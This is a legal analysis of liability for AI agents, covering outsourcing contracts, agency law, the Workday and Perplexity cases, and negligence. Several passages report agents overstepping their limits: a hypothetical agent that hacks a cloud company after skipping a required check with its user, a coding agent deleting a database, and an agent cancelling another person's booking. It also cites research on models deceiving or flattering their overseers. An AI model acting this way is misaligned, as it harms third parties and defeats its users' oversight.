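Outsourcing contracts generally include a warranty that the work will be professional and workmanlike. Mayer Brown would apply this warranty to the people who build and monitor the agent, and also to the agent's own work, as if a person had done it. The customer could then show a breach by comparing the agent's step with what a competent employee would have done, without having to show that an engineer was careless. This warranty still wouldn't cover mistakes that a competent employee could make. Mayer Brown adds a second warranty, that the service will materially conform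 to the delegation of authority. If the agent made a payment well above its limit, the provider would be in breach even if everyone had taken care.

A SaaS provider might commit to a service level of 99.99 per cent availability, but this does little to protect the client if the agent is available and making expensive errors. Mayer Brown suggests measuring outcomes, for example by requiring the agent to process 99 per cent of invoices correctly against the purchase order. If the provider misses the target, it owes a service credit, usually a reduction in the fee. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues, 2026) includes accuracy targets and service credits in a set of model terms drafted for buyers.

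Performance targets do little to protect the customer from a single disastrous error. An agent that handles 10,000 invoices a month could get 100 wrong and still meet a 99 per cent target, whether the errors were worth £5 or £500,000 each. The target can even hurt the customer if the contract makes service credits the customer's only remedy for poor performance, which Mayer Brown notes some providers want.

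**Indemnities.** Many SaaS providers indemnify customers only against claims that the software infringes someone's intellectual property. Mayer Brown suggests extending this to third-party claims that arise when an agent acts outside its delegated authority or its guardrails, for instance by discriminating between job applicants. The provider could exclude harm caused by the customer's misconfiguration or faulty data, or by any action that the customer's staff approved when the agent referred it to them. Vorys' version covers losses as well as claims, but only if the agent's unauthorised action resulted from the provider's breach or from a failure of safeguards that the provider controlled. Under either version, the customer has to show both that the agent went wrong and why.

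Records of the agent's decisions may determine whether the contract's other clauses apply. Mayer Brown recommends requiring the provider to log every decision and let the customer inspect the logs. Buddle Findlay's *Agentic AI* also recommends stating who must watch for harmful actions and what the provider must do on finding one, such as notifying the customer and fixing the problem. Bristows adds a right to suspend the agent quickly, which could limit the damage if the agent keeps repeating an error.

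### An agent that pays a fraudster

Suppose a manufacturer uses AI to handle its bills. A criminal poses as one of its regular suppliers and emails an invoice for £40,000 with new bank details. The money goes to the criminal's account and disappears, and the real supplier still expects to be paid.

A manufacturer might use AI like a consultant who writes reports. The software matches an invoice to an order and recommends payment, and an employee looks at the recommendation and sends the money. If the bank details on the invoice had been altered, the manufacturer would ordinarily bear the loss, because its employee had the chance to check them. It might have a claim if the provider had promised to detect altered details, but providers of such tools commonly disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of their output.

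Under the equivalent of staff augmentation, the accounts manager tells the AI to match each invoice to an order, update the supplier's bank details from the latest email, and pay anything under £50,000. The AI follows this procedure exactly. The manufacturer again bears the loss because it dictated the step the criminal exploited, much as the government dictated the thickness of the foundations in *Balfour Beatty*. The answer would change if the AI had departed from the procedure, for example by paying an invoice that matched no order.

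In the managed-service version, the manufacturer asks only that valid invoices be paid on time, and the provider decides how its agent will check them. If the contract guarantees that the agent will pay only valid invoices, the provider has failed to deliver the promised result, however convincing the fraud was, and owes the £40,000, subject to any liability cap.

If the contract promises only workmanlike performance, the parties would have to argue about what a competent accounts clerk would have done. A clerk who sees new bank details should call the supplier on a number already on file, so an agent that skipped this check would probably put the provider in breach. But if the criminal had also taken over the supplier's phone line, a good clerk might have paid too. The manufacturer would then bear a residual loss, even though it had given the agent broad discretion.

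The other clauses might help less than the manufacturer expects. One wrong payment in 10,000 would not trigger a service credit. Mayer Brown's indemnity covers claims by outsiders, but the manufacturer has lost its own money, and the real supplier is only asking for money it was already owed. The logs could also weaken the manufacturer's case if they show that the agent had flagged the new bank details and an employee had clicked "approve".

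Faegre Drinker lists a transfer to the wrong recipient among the risks that standard SaaS agreements do not account for. A manufacturer that bought its agent under such an agreement would be using a managed service on terms written for software. Its lack of control might have been a good reason to negotiate different terms, but the terms it signed would still apply.

### How a provider differs from a contractor

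Pillsbury describes its approach as customer-protective. Its primer is advice to buyers on what to seek, and a provider's lawyer would probably start closer to GitLaw's template. A provider could also object that the comparison with a consultant assumes things about human contractors that are not true of a company selling software.

A human contractor who takes responsibility for an outcome usually knows what the job is. Before agreeing to run the manufacturer's accounts, an outsourcing firm could ask how suppliers change their bank details, refuse to start until the manufacturer had cleaned up its records, and quote a higher price if the invoices were large. Once work began, it could supervise the clerks. An AI provider, by contrast, may sell the same agent to thousands of customers at a flat price and never see their tasks. If one customer's invoices average £200 and another's average £200,000,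 the same error costs a thousand times more at the second company, though both pay the same subscription.

The agent can sometimes ask questions or refuse work, but this does not put the provider in the contractor's position. In the Singapore hypothetical, the agent recognised that it should consult Alice but went ahead without doing so. Even if it had asked her, Company Y would not have heard the question or had a chance to raise its price.

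Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) describes how contracts divide risk between a client and an integrator, a firm that builds agents into the client's existing systems. An integrator that works at the client's direction typically charges for its time, and the client bears the cost of overruns. An integrator that commits to a result for a fixed fee adds a risk premium, especially if it has to commit before investigating the client's systems. It will also insist on listing what it needs from the client, such as access to data and timely decisions, so that it can show who caused a failure.

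Mayer Brown recommends that whoever has the right and the practical ability to make a decision should generally bear more of the risk. It concedes that this principle is often hard to apply. An agent may fail because of poor client data, an unwritten business rule or a change to another company's model, and no single party fully controls all of these.

#### Pricing by outcome

One reply to the objection is that providers don't have to charge a flat price. GitLaw's template allows a fee for each outcome, and Mottau and McNamara's *AI agents: redefining outsourcing* reports growing interest in gain-share pricing, where the supplier takes a share of the savings it produces. In Mayer Brown's example, each second cut from a process is worth $100 a month to the client, who pays the integrator $50 a month for each second saved. A provider paid this way has to learn something about the customer's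 business and can earn more where the stakes are higher. Under UNIDROIT's second factor, linking the price to success is also a sign that the supplier promised a result.

But a provider can risk its fee without taking responsibility for the damage. If it charges £2 for each invoice paid correctly, it loses £2 to the fraud, while the manufacturer loses £40,000. Faegre Drinker warns that gain-sharing can show the return on an agent without resolving concerns about its accuracy. Outcome pricing makes it fairer to ask the provider for a guarantee, but the customer still has to get the provider to agree to one.

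#### Monitoring by the provider

The other reply is that the provider can watch the work. Faegre Drinker suggests that the vendor run the agent itself and sell the customer a finished service, remaining responsible for quality as an ordinary outsourcing firm would. Mottau and McNamara describe outsourcing firms that use agents and have human staff monitor them. These providers can see the tasks, intervene, and decline work that goes badly, so they are much like the consultant in Pillsbury's third arrangement.

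A customer that does the monitoring is in a weaker position in practice and perhaps in law. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, notes that making oversight the customer's job raises questions about the supplier's liability for errors, even though customers can only make spot checks. Stoel Rives' *Securing and Contracting Agentic AI* warns that excellent clauses can make a customer feel safer than it is if it lacks the staff to watch the agent, follow changes to the model and shut it down.

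To monitor an agent, a provider needs access to the agent's inputs and outputs as well as staff to review them. Mayer Brown reports that many companies want agents to run inside their own systems, because their privacy and security rules favour keeping the inputs and outputs there. A provider that cannot see them cannot supervise the agent as an outsourcing firm supervises its clerks. A customer that wants the provider to bear the risk of a managed service may therefore have to share the data the agent handles, such as invoices.

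## When the user answers for the agent and when the vendor does

A manufacturer's contract with its AI provider does not bind a supplier who has accepted an order from the manufacturer's AI agent, or a stranger whom the agent has defamed. Both need to know who is responsible for what the agent did. When a person acts for a client, courts apply agency law, which determines when one person's acts count as another's. Under this law, broad discretion can increase or reduce the client's liability. A client who gives a helper more freedom to make deals must honour more of them. But a client who hires someone to reach a result by their own methods is usually not liable for wrongs that person commits along the way, such as negligence or defamation.

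American judges often rely on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) quotes its definition of agency, in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. An agent in this sense is always a person or a company, so the term "legal agent" helps avoid confusion with AI agents.

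### Authority to make deals

A legal agent's actual authority covers what the principal tells it to do and, because no principal can spell out everything, whatever else the agent reasonably understands the task to require. In Riedl and Desai's example, somebody asks an agent to have a document delivered by ten the next morning for at most $100. UPS charges $95 and the postal service $75. An agent who chooses UPS because the postal service has been unreliable lately has probably acted within its authority, so the principal pays the extra $20. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded its authority and owes the principal the $50 above the limit.

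If the principal had said only that the document must arrive by ten, the agent might well have had authority to spend the $150. Under the Restatement, authority covers acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, so an agent given a broader objective has authority to do more. A company that tells its AI agent to do whatever is necessary to keep a factory supplied will struggle to deny that it authorized an expensive rush order. It has a better case if nobody could reasonably connect the purchase with the factory. The test depends on what the agent reasonably understood, which is hard to apply to software, so a court would presumably ask what a reasonable person with the same instructions would have understood.

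An agent can commit its principal even when it acts outside its actual authority, if it has apparent authority. An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for the principal. If a company gives its AI agent a purchasing department's email address and has paid for the last twenty orders, a supplier can reasonably assume that the company will pay for the next one. A spending cap in the agent's instructions would not help the company, because the supplier never saw it.

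But the outsider's belief must be reasonable. In 2023 a man coaxed a California car dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell him a new Chevrolet for one dollar, and he could hardly have claimed to believe the dealer had approved the price. The agent's own assurance that it may sign is not enough either. To claim the sponsorship money on this ground, the organisers in Davos would have needed to point to something Heyneman himself had done, such as letting the agent write in his name.

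A user cannot avoid a contract in the United States merely because no human looked at it. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows programs to form contracts even if nobody reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. The Act calls these programs "electronic agents" but does not make them legal agents with duties of their own.

When an agent's apparent authority binds a principal to a purchase the principal didn't authorize, agency law normally gives the principal a claim against the agent. If a clerk overspends by $50, the principal must pay the supplier, but the clerk has to repay the principal. An AI agent has no money, so the user must absorb the $50 unless some other person or company has to repay it.

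### Employees and independent contractors

Most of the damage in the 2026 incidents did not come from contracts. For harm outside contracts, the client's liability usually depends on whether the helper is an employee. Under the Restatement, an employee is a legal agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of the work. The employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that the employee commits within the scope of employment. That scope covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any of the employer's purposes. For example, an employer is liable for the harm a delivery driver causes by running a red light to arrive on time, but generally not for harm the driver causes while taking the van on a fishing trip.

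This test tends to make employers liable for overzealous helpers. If Alice, the customer in the Singapore hypothetical, had employed a human assistant who hacked a cloud company to get her into a class, the assistant would have been trying to serve her. The crime alone would not put the act outside the scope of employment. Some judges have gone further. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship at night turned some valves on the wall of a floating dry dock, and the ship slid off its blocks and partly sank. The federal appeals court in New York held the government liable even though he was not serving any Coast Guard purpose, because harm from sailors coming and going is a characteristic risk of running ships.

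An independent contractor chooses their own methods, and the client is usually not liable for the contractor's wrongs. A homeowner who hires a roofing firm does not pay when the firm's van hits a cyclist. A user who asks an AI agent only for a result and leaves the method open is much more like the homeowner than an employer. Pillsbury's comparison with a managed service therefore has some support in agency law as well as contract law.

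Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that courts examine both the contract and the control a client exercises before classifying the relationship. They assume that the person using an AI agent has enough control to be vicariously liable. That assumption is open to dispute because the factors courts traditionally consider, listed in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), give mixed results for AI.

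| Factor | Suggests an employee | Suggests a contractor | An AI agent that pays a company's bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the details | The client directs them | The worker chooses them | The customer could direct them but may set only the outcome |
| Tools and workplace | The client supplies them | The worker supplies them | The customer supplies accounts and data, the provider supplies the software |
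| Payment | By time | By the job | Usually a subscription, sometimes a fee per outcome |
| Duration | Open-ended | Until the job is finished | Usually open-ended |
| Place in the client's business | Part of its regular work | Outside its regular work | Part of its regular work |
| Separate business | The worker has none | The worker runs one | The provider runs one |

Broad discretion does not by itself determine who answers for the agent. A hospital can be its surgeons' employer even though it does not tell them where to cut, because the test for employment includes the right to control the work as well as the control actually exercised. A customer who could have required approval for every payment, but chose not to, has arguably kept that right. If so, granting broad discretion matters less than whether the product let the customer take it back.

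#### When hiring a contractor is not a defence

A client can be liable for its own carelessness in choosing a contractor. Gabison and Xian would extend this to AI agents. A company that picks an unsuitable agent for a task, or fails to supervise it reasonably, could then be negligent even if the law does not treat the agent's acts as the company's. Gabison and Xian also suggest that when an AI agent passes part of its task to other agents, the user is more likely to face a claim for poor supervision than for poor selection.

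Dangerous work is another exception. Someone who hires a firm to blast rock beside a busy road cannot leave the whole risk with the firm, because blasting there is inherently dangerous. The exception covers only dangers that the client knows, or has reason to know, are inherent in the work. Hacking is not inherent in signing up for a class, so the exception probably would not apply to Alice. It might apply to a company that sends an agent to look for weaknesses in live computer systems.

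Some duties also stay with the client whoever does the work. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed about three months after she had paid a mechanic to overhaul them, and she hit another car. The mechanic had been careless, and she had no reason to suspect a problem. The Supreme Court of California still held her liable because a car owner's duty to maintain the brakes is non-delegable, meaning that the owner remains responsible even after hiring someone else to do the work. She could still try to recover the money from the mechanic. Similarly, an employer cannot avoid its duty not to discriminate by handing recruitment to an outside firm. For duties like these, giving an agent broad discretion does not protect the deployer from the victim's claim, though it may help the deployer recover from the provider afterwards.

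### The case for holding the user responsible

The user decided that the agent should act, picked the task, connected the accounts, chose the moment, and expected to keep the benefit. Andrew would have got the gym place, and the operator whose agent attacked the software maintainer would have got the credit for any accepted code. Either could have asked the agent to propose each step and wait for approval. A user who saves time by skipping that check has a weak claim to shift the resulting loss to a stranger, or to a company that didn't know about the task.

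The American Law Institute took a similar position in 2006, in a Restatement comment that treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, the user faces the same legal consequences as with any other instrument, even if neither the user nor the designer anticipated the malfunction. On this view, a program's capability does not relieve its user of responsibility. However, the comment was written with the programs of its time in mind, not software that writes its own plan.

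Another argument for holding the user liable is that the user resembles an employer. A company is usually liable when its clerk gives a customer false information. If replacing the clerk with software ended that liability, companies would have a reason to automate the jobs in which mistakes hurt outsiders. Injured customers would also lose the one defendant they can easily identify, because they know which shop or airline they dealt with but have no way of knowing whose model answered their question.

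Air Canada tried something close to that defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt took the trip and then applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused.

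Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, it had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

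*Moffatt* is good evidence that a deployer cannot escape liability by blaming its software when a customer relies on it, though the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts. It is weaker evidence about who bears the risk when an agent has broad discretion. The chatbot answered a question that Air Canada knew the answer to and could have tested, and Rivers based the decision on the airline's own lack of care, without having to classify the chatbot as an employee or contractor. Air Canada gave no details of how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not consider whether an outside vendor should reimburse the airline. A deployer that loses a case like Moffatt's can still have a good claim against its supplier.

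### What the user could not see or choose

A user can reply that choosing a task is different from choosing how to do it, which is why Yao's classification of human-AI interaction separates the two. Alice chose the task but not the hack. She had also told the assistant to consult her first, which is the precaution that those who hold users responsible say they should take.

Approving every step makes the agent much less convenient, and it protects the user only if each request for approval describes the step accurately and the user understands it. Gabison and Xian point to research in which language models flattered or deceived the people overseeing them. They add that users may be unable to tell whether an agent has a defect, and that those who find one may have no way to change how the agent works.

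Employers might find this reply unpersuasive, because vicarious liability has never required control over the particular harmful step. The Coast Guard had to pay for what its drunken sailor did, though it neither chose nor saw the act. But an employer interviews its workers, trains them, and can discipline or dismiss them, and those powers help to justify making it pay for acts it never ordered. A consumer who subscribes to an assistant can only dismiss it. To the extent that software can be trained or disciplined, those powers belong to the provider and the model developer.

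The reply is therefore much stronger for Alice than for a bank. A bank can test an agent for months on old transactions, restrict its permissions, and assign staff to review its work. It has many of the powers over its agent that an employer has over a clerk. A rule that treated every grant of discretion alike would be either too harsh on Alice or too lenient on the bank.

### Why software cannot be the legal agent

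When a human contractor causes harm, the victim can sue the contractor, and the client often escapes liability. *Agents Aren’t Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, explains why an AI agent cannot take the contractor's place and relieve its user of liability in this way. Software cannot make an agreement, hold property or lose a professional licence. Programming it to behave dutifully does not put it under a legal duty. It has no assets to pay damages and no freedom to lose, so the threat of liability cannot influence it as it would a person.

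The Restatement also requires the agent to consent to act for the principal and under the principal's control, and Gabison and Xian argue that current AI agents cannot do this. Granting software legal personality would not necessarily solve the problem. A legislature could create an AI company with a bank account, much as Wyoming has allowed organisations run partly by code to register as companies. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that this company would still be a poor legal agent, because several parties set the rules it follows.

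A human agent owes undivided loyalty to the principal, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the developer that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the provider that wrote its built-in instructions, and the user, whose wishes generally come last when they conflict with the others. Complete loyalty to the user would also be undesirable, because the AI agent would then carry out illegal or harmful orders. Because its loyalty is divided, the software also cannot be a subagent, someone an agent appoints to do part of the work. A subagent must answer personally to the principal and put the principal's interests above those of the agent who appointed it.

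#### Putting the provider in the contractor's place

*Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the provider, which would then take full responsibility for what the software does. In its example, a fictional literary agency called LitAI uses AI to pitch a first-time author's book to hundreds of publishers. The author's agreement is with LitAI, a company that has money and a reputation and can owe duties and pay damages. It makes little difference to the author whether a person or a program writes the emails.

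A legal agent may not profit secretly from its position. Riedl and Desai point out that if a shopping agent were human, it would break the duty of loyalty by secretly favouring retailers who pay its provider. If the provider is the user's legal agent, the user could bring that claim against the provider without having to show that the software malfunctioned.

LitAI is an easy case because it sells representation, but many providers sell something closer to a tool. *Agents Aren't Agents* itself finds no agency relationship when a person uses Cursor to update a blog, because Cursor does not act in its own name. If that is right, PocketOS could not treat Cursor as its legal agent for the database deletion either, even though the coding agent chose that step. Because agency requires consent, a provider can also try to avoid it by writing in its terms that it does not act on the user's behalf.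 Courts look at the substance of a relationship as well as its label, but they are reluctant to find that a company agreed to a role it expressly refused.

A further difficulty affects victims more than users. An outsourcing firm is vicariously liable for its clerks, but Company Y uses software instead of clerks. If Y counts as the contractor, the victims of the data leak know whom to sue, but they still need either a rule that treats the hack as Y's own act or evidence that Y was careless.

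Courts can more easily find a rule for who answers for an AI agent's words than for its actions. In June 2026 a German court ruled that the AI summaries Google shows with its search results are Google's own statements. A company answers directly for its own false statements, so there is no need to decide whether the software resembles an employee. Rivers treated Air Canada's chatbot in much the same way. Google trains the model, supplies the product and publishes the result, so the German ruling does not show who should answer when different companies do these things. If a newspaper published summaries from the same model under its own name, the newspaper and Google could each say that the words belonged to the other.

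### Workday and the job applicants

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a judge has allowed people to sue a software vendor as the legal agent of its customers. Workday sells recruitment software by subscription. Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use it and has been rejected every time. He sued Workday in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability.

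The federal laws Mobley relied on mainly bind employers, and Workday had not been his employer or even a prospective one. He first argued that Workday was an employment agency, which those laws also cover. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that claim in January 2024 because he had not alleged enough to support it, according to Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicant’s Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He then argued that Workday was an indirect employer or an employer's agent. The agent theory was promising because the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents.

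Workday answered that it only supplied a tool that applied its customers' criteria. In July 2024 Lin allowed the agent theory to go ahead, and according to the law firm Seyfarth she therefore did not need to rule on whether Workday was an indirect employer. She quoted the main part of her reasoning the following year, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated traditional hiring functions, including rejecting applicants, to Workday's tools. The software, she wrote, was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but taking part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin also worried in the 2024 ruling that distinguishing between human and software decision-makers could gut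 anti-discrimination law.

Suppose an employer tells a program to remove every applicant without a driving licence. The employer wrote that rule and can see exactly what it will do. Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with the job advertisement and reports the match as strong, good, fair or low. The employer wrote the advertisement but did not decide how CVs would be graded against it. If the grading disadvantages older applicants, the vendor has contributed something that the employer never specified.

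Lin's distinction closely matches the argument about discretion. A vendor supplies a tool if its software follows the customer's rules, but may be performing the customer's function if the software decides what the customer left open. The second case doesn't require full automation. Workday told the court that its software made no recommendations and that customers could turn its features off or ignore the results. Lin replied in the 2025 order that taking part in a decision covers more than automatically rejecting applicants. An AI agent that only ranks suppliers for a human buyer could therefore be treated the same way as one that places the orders.

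But the ruling adds a defendant without releasing the employers, who still owe applicants their own duty not to discriminate. It also depends on statutes that name agents as possible defendants. A motorist injured by an AI agent's customer, or a company whose data the agent deletes, would usually have no such statute to rely on.

A later ruling left Workday more exposed under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 Workday argued that its liability as an agent must depend on its customers' liability. Lin disagreed and, following the California Supreme Court's decision in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities on the employer's behalf. A vendor therefore cannot defend itself by showing that each employer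 would have had a good defence. She also held that the plaintiffs had adequately tied their claims to California by alleging that Workday designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there.

#### Where the case stands

No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anybody. In the 2024 ruling, Lin assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, as judges must at that stage. In May 2025, she allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim, on a basis she described as preliminary. HR Dive reported that early in 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants.

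More than 15,000 people have now joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, whether they applied to the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature or to nearly 500 that had not. That comparison would matter a great deal if the employers and jobs in the two groups were otherwise alike, but applicants reporting the same kinds of results does not show that both groups rejected people at the same rate.

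Workday also describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions", and argues that whether it acted as an agent can only be judged job by job, because each customer configures the features and each recruiter chooses how far to follow the recommendations. More than 11,500 organisations use its software. Lin concluded in 2025 that differences in how much weight employers gave the recommendations did not prevent a common claim, but she was then applying a lenient test. If she accepts Workday's argument at the hearing on 9 March 2027, a vendor might be the legal agent of one customer but only a toolmaker for another that bought the same product.

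### Perplexity and the Amazon shoppers

Perplexity, which makes a shopping agent, has persuaded an appeals court that the user, not the company, performed the disputed act. Its Comet web browser has an optional AI assistant that can find and buy goods on sites such as Amazon. Amazon tried to block the assistant and sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued.

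The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) explains that the decision depended heavily on the software's design. Comet runs on the user's own computer. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user "accesses" Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not. They also concluded that the assistant could not be the one gaining access because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it may be (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

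Perplexity won because it had not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so the court did not have to decide whose permission it needed. The ruling therefore does not establish that a user's permission protects the agent's maker. In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court held a company liable for continuing to use people's Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the account holders had given permission. The judges distinguished that case without overruling it. A provider that runs its agents on its own servers and connects from there to other companies' websites could not argue that it had not accessed their computers. WSGR Data Advisor advises makers of agents to avoid such direct connections.

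That is an odd place to draw the line between user and provider. Moving the browser from the customer's laptop to the provider's data centre doesn't change the task, the customer's freedom to supervise, or the provider's influence over each click. Perplexity's servers sent the assistant instructions throughout its time on Amazon's pages. The result makes more sense as an interpretation of one statute. Because that statute carries criminal penalties, the judges resolved doubts against liability. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

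The judges said explicitly that their ruling did not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including under tort claims (civil claims for wrongs such as negligence). Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision weakened website owners' power to set terms for potentially destructive agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Perplexity has avoided a temporary ban, but the lawsuit has gone back to the district court and is still undecided.

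The reasoning may be worse for users than for Perplexity. The judges observed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, raises the possibility that Amazon might now bring claims against the people who operate the assistant. He also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated a company whose software helped brokers buy up scarce concert tickets. Goldman thinks that courts may have to examine exactly what each provider does to help its users, and that at some still undefined point the provider legally becomes the one acting.

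*Mobley* and *Amazon* are compatible because the statute in *Mobley* covers an employer's agents, while the one in *Amazon* covers anyone who gains access to a computer. But the courts reasoned differently. Lin considered how much the vendor's software contributed to the hiring decision, while the Ninth Circuit considered whose computer was connected to Amazon's. The assistant's freedom to choose its own clicks did not change the Ninth Circuit's answer.

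Suppose a court applied the Ninth Circuit's approach to the Singapore hypothetical, in which an agent does real damage, and that Company Y's assistant runs in a browser on Alice's laptop, as Comet would. The court would then find that Alice, rather than Y, had accessed the cloud company's servers. But the statute requires intentional access, and Alice was asleep and did not intend any. The cloud company and the people whose data leaked would have no claim under the anti-hacking law against either Alice or Y, and would instead have to show that somebody had been negligent or had supplied a defective product.

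## Negligence and product defect when nobody foresaw the harmful step

A stranger harmed by an AI agent usually has no contract to rely on, and any claim under agency law may be against a user who did nothing wrong or has no money. The remaining claims are that a company was careless or sold a defective product. Both are easier to win when the harmful step was predictable. But an agent with broad discretion may take a step that neither its user nor its provider thought of, and the provider will want to use that in its defence.

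### A negligence claim over a gym place

A negligence claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused harm that is not too remote. Harm is too remote if it is too weakly connected to the carelessness for the defendant to have to pay for it. The gym case had no commercial seller, so suppose that a company had sold Andrew his agent and that the member who lost a place on the waitlist sued the company.

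The claim would probably fail at the first stage because the member suffered no injury or property damage, and common-law courts recognise a duty to protect strangers from purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. This obstacle has little to do with AI. Ramakrishnan gives a more serious example in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer, existing American negligence law gives the consumer no claim, because the developer had no duty to prevent that kind of loss.

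The claim is stronger if the class was a supervised session for people recovering from heart attacks, and the displaced member exercised alone instead and collapsed, because courts find a duty most readily when someone is physically injured. But some American states decide whether a duty exists partly by whether the harm was foreseeable, so a judge who finds the events too strange can end the case before a jury considers the provider's precautions. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) regards this as the most urgent point for reform, and wants judges in those states to accept as foreseeable that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, leaving the details of the case to later stages. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the member who merely missed a class.

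To decide breach, the court asks what a reasonable provider would have done. Andrew's open-ended goal helps the claimant here, because a company that sells an agent to choose its own steps knows that the agent will meet obstacles nobody listed. The company so has good reason to build in general safeguards, such as asking the user before cancelling anything. If Andrew had specified every step, the company could more plausibly have left the precautions to him.

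The open-ended goal causes more trouble when the claimant has to prove causation, which means showing that a proper safeguard would have prevented the harm. Andrew told the agent to reverse the cancellation, so he would probably have refused if it had asked him first. But the provider could reply that an agent blocked from one shortcut might have found another. Running the task again may not settle this, because the same model can choose different steps each time. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, consider such inquiries intractable and would replace them with liability schemes that avoid the question. Herbosch is less pessimistic, because courts already face a similar difficulty in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure how a patient would have responded to proper treatment.

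Finally, the provider could argue that the harm was too remote, because no reasonable company would have imagined a booking agent finding an unguarded cancel command and a heart patient collapsing as a result. An agent with more freedom can take more routes to a result, which makes it easier to describe any one of them as a freak event.

### How much the provider must have foreseen

Liability can depend on how a court describes the risk, as two British burns cases show. In the Scottish case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. In the English case *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a lid into a vat of molten chemicals,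 and a reaction that nobody had known about threw the liquid over a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal ruled against the man because his employer could have foreseen a splash but not an eruption.

Abungu expects the same contest over AI agents, with claimants describing the risk in general terms and defendants describing the particular chain of events. In Australia, where the gym is, the claimant could cite *Chapman v Hearse* (1961). A careless driver caused a crash, a doctor stopped to help him, and another careless driver killed the doctor. The High Court held the first driver partly responsible. It required only that consequences of the same general character be foreseeable, not the precise sequence.

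*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) argues for the broader reading. Lior divides AI risks into misuse, malfunction and alignment failures, in which a system pursues different goals from those people gave it. Alignment failures are the hardest for courts, because experts constantly warn of them but cannot say what form the next one will take. Lior thinks it is fair to hold companies responsible for the general risk, since they know about it and sell the technology anyway. Otherwise, companies and users could both avoid liability by pointing to the alignment problem. American law can accommodate this reading, because the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* lets whoever decides the facts use "judgment and common sense" to choose how generally to describe the risk.

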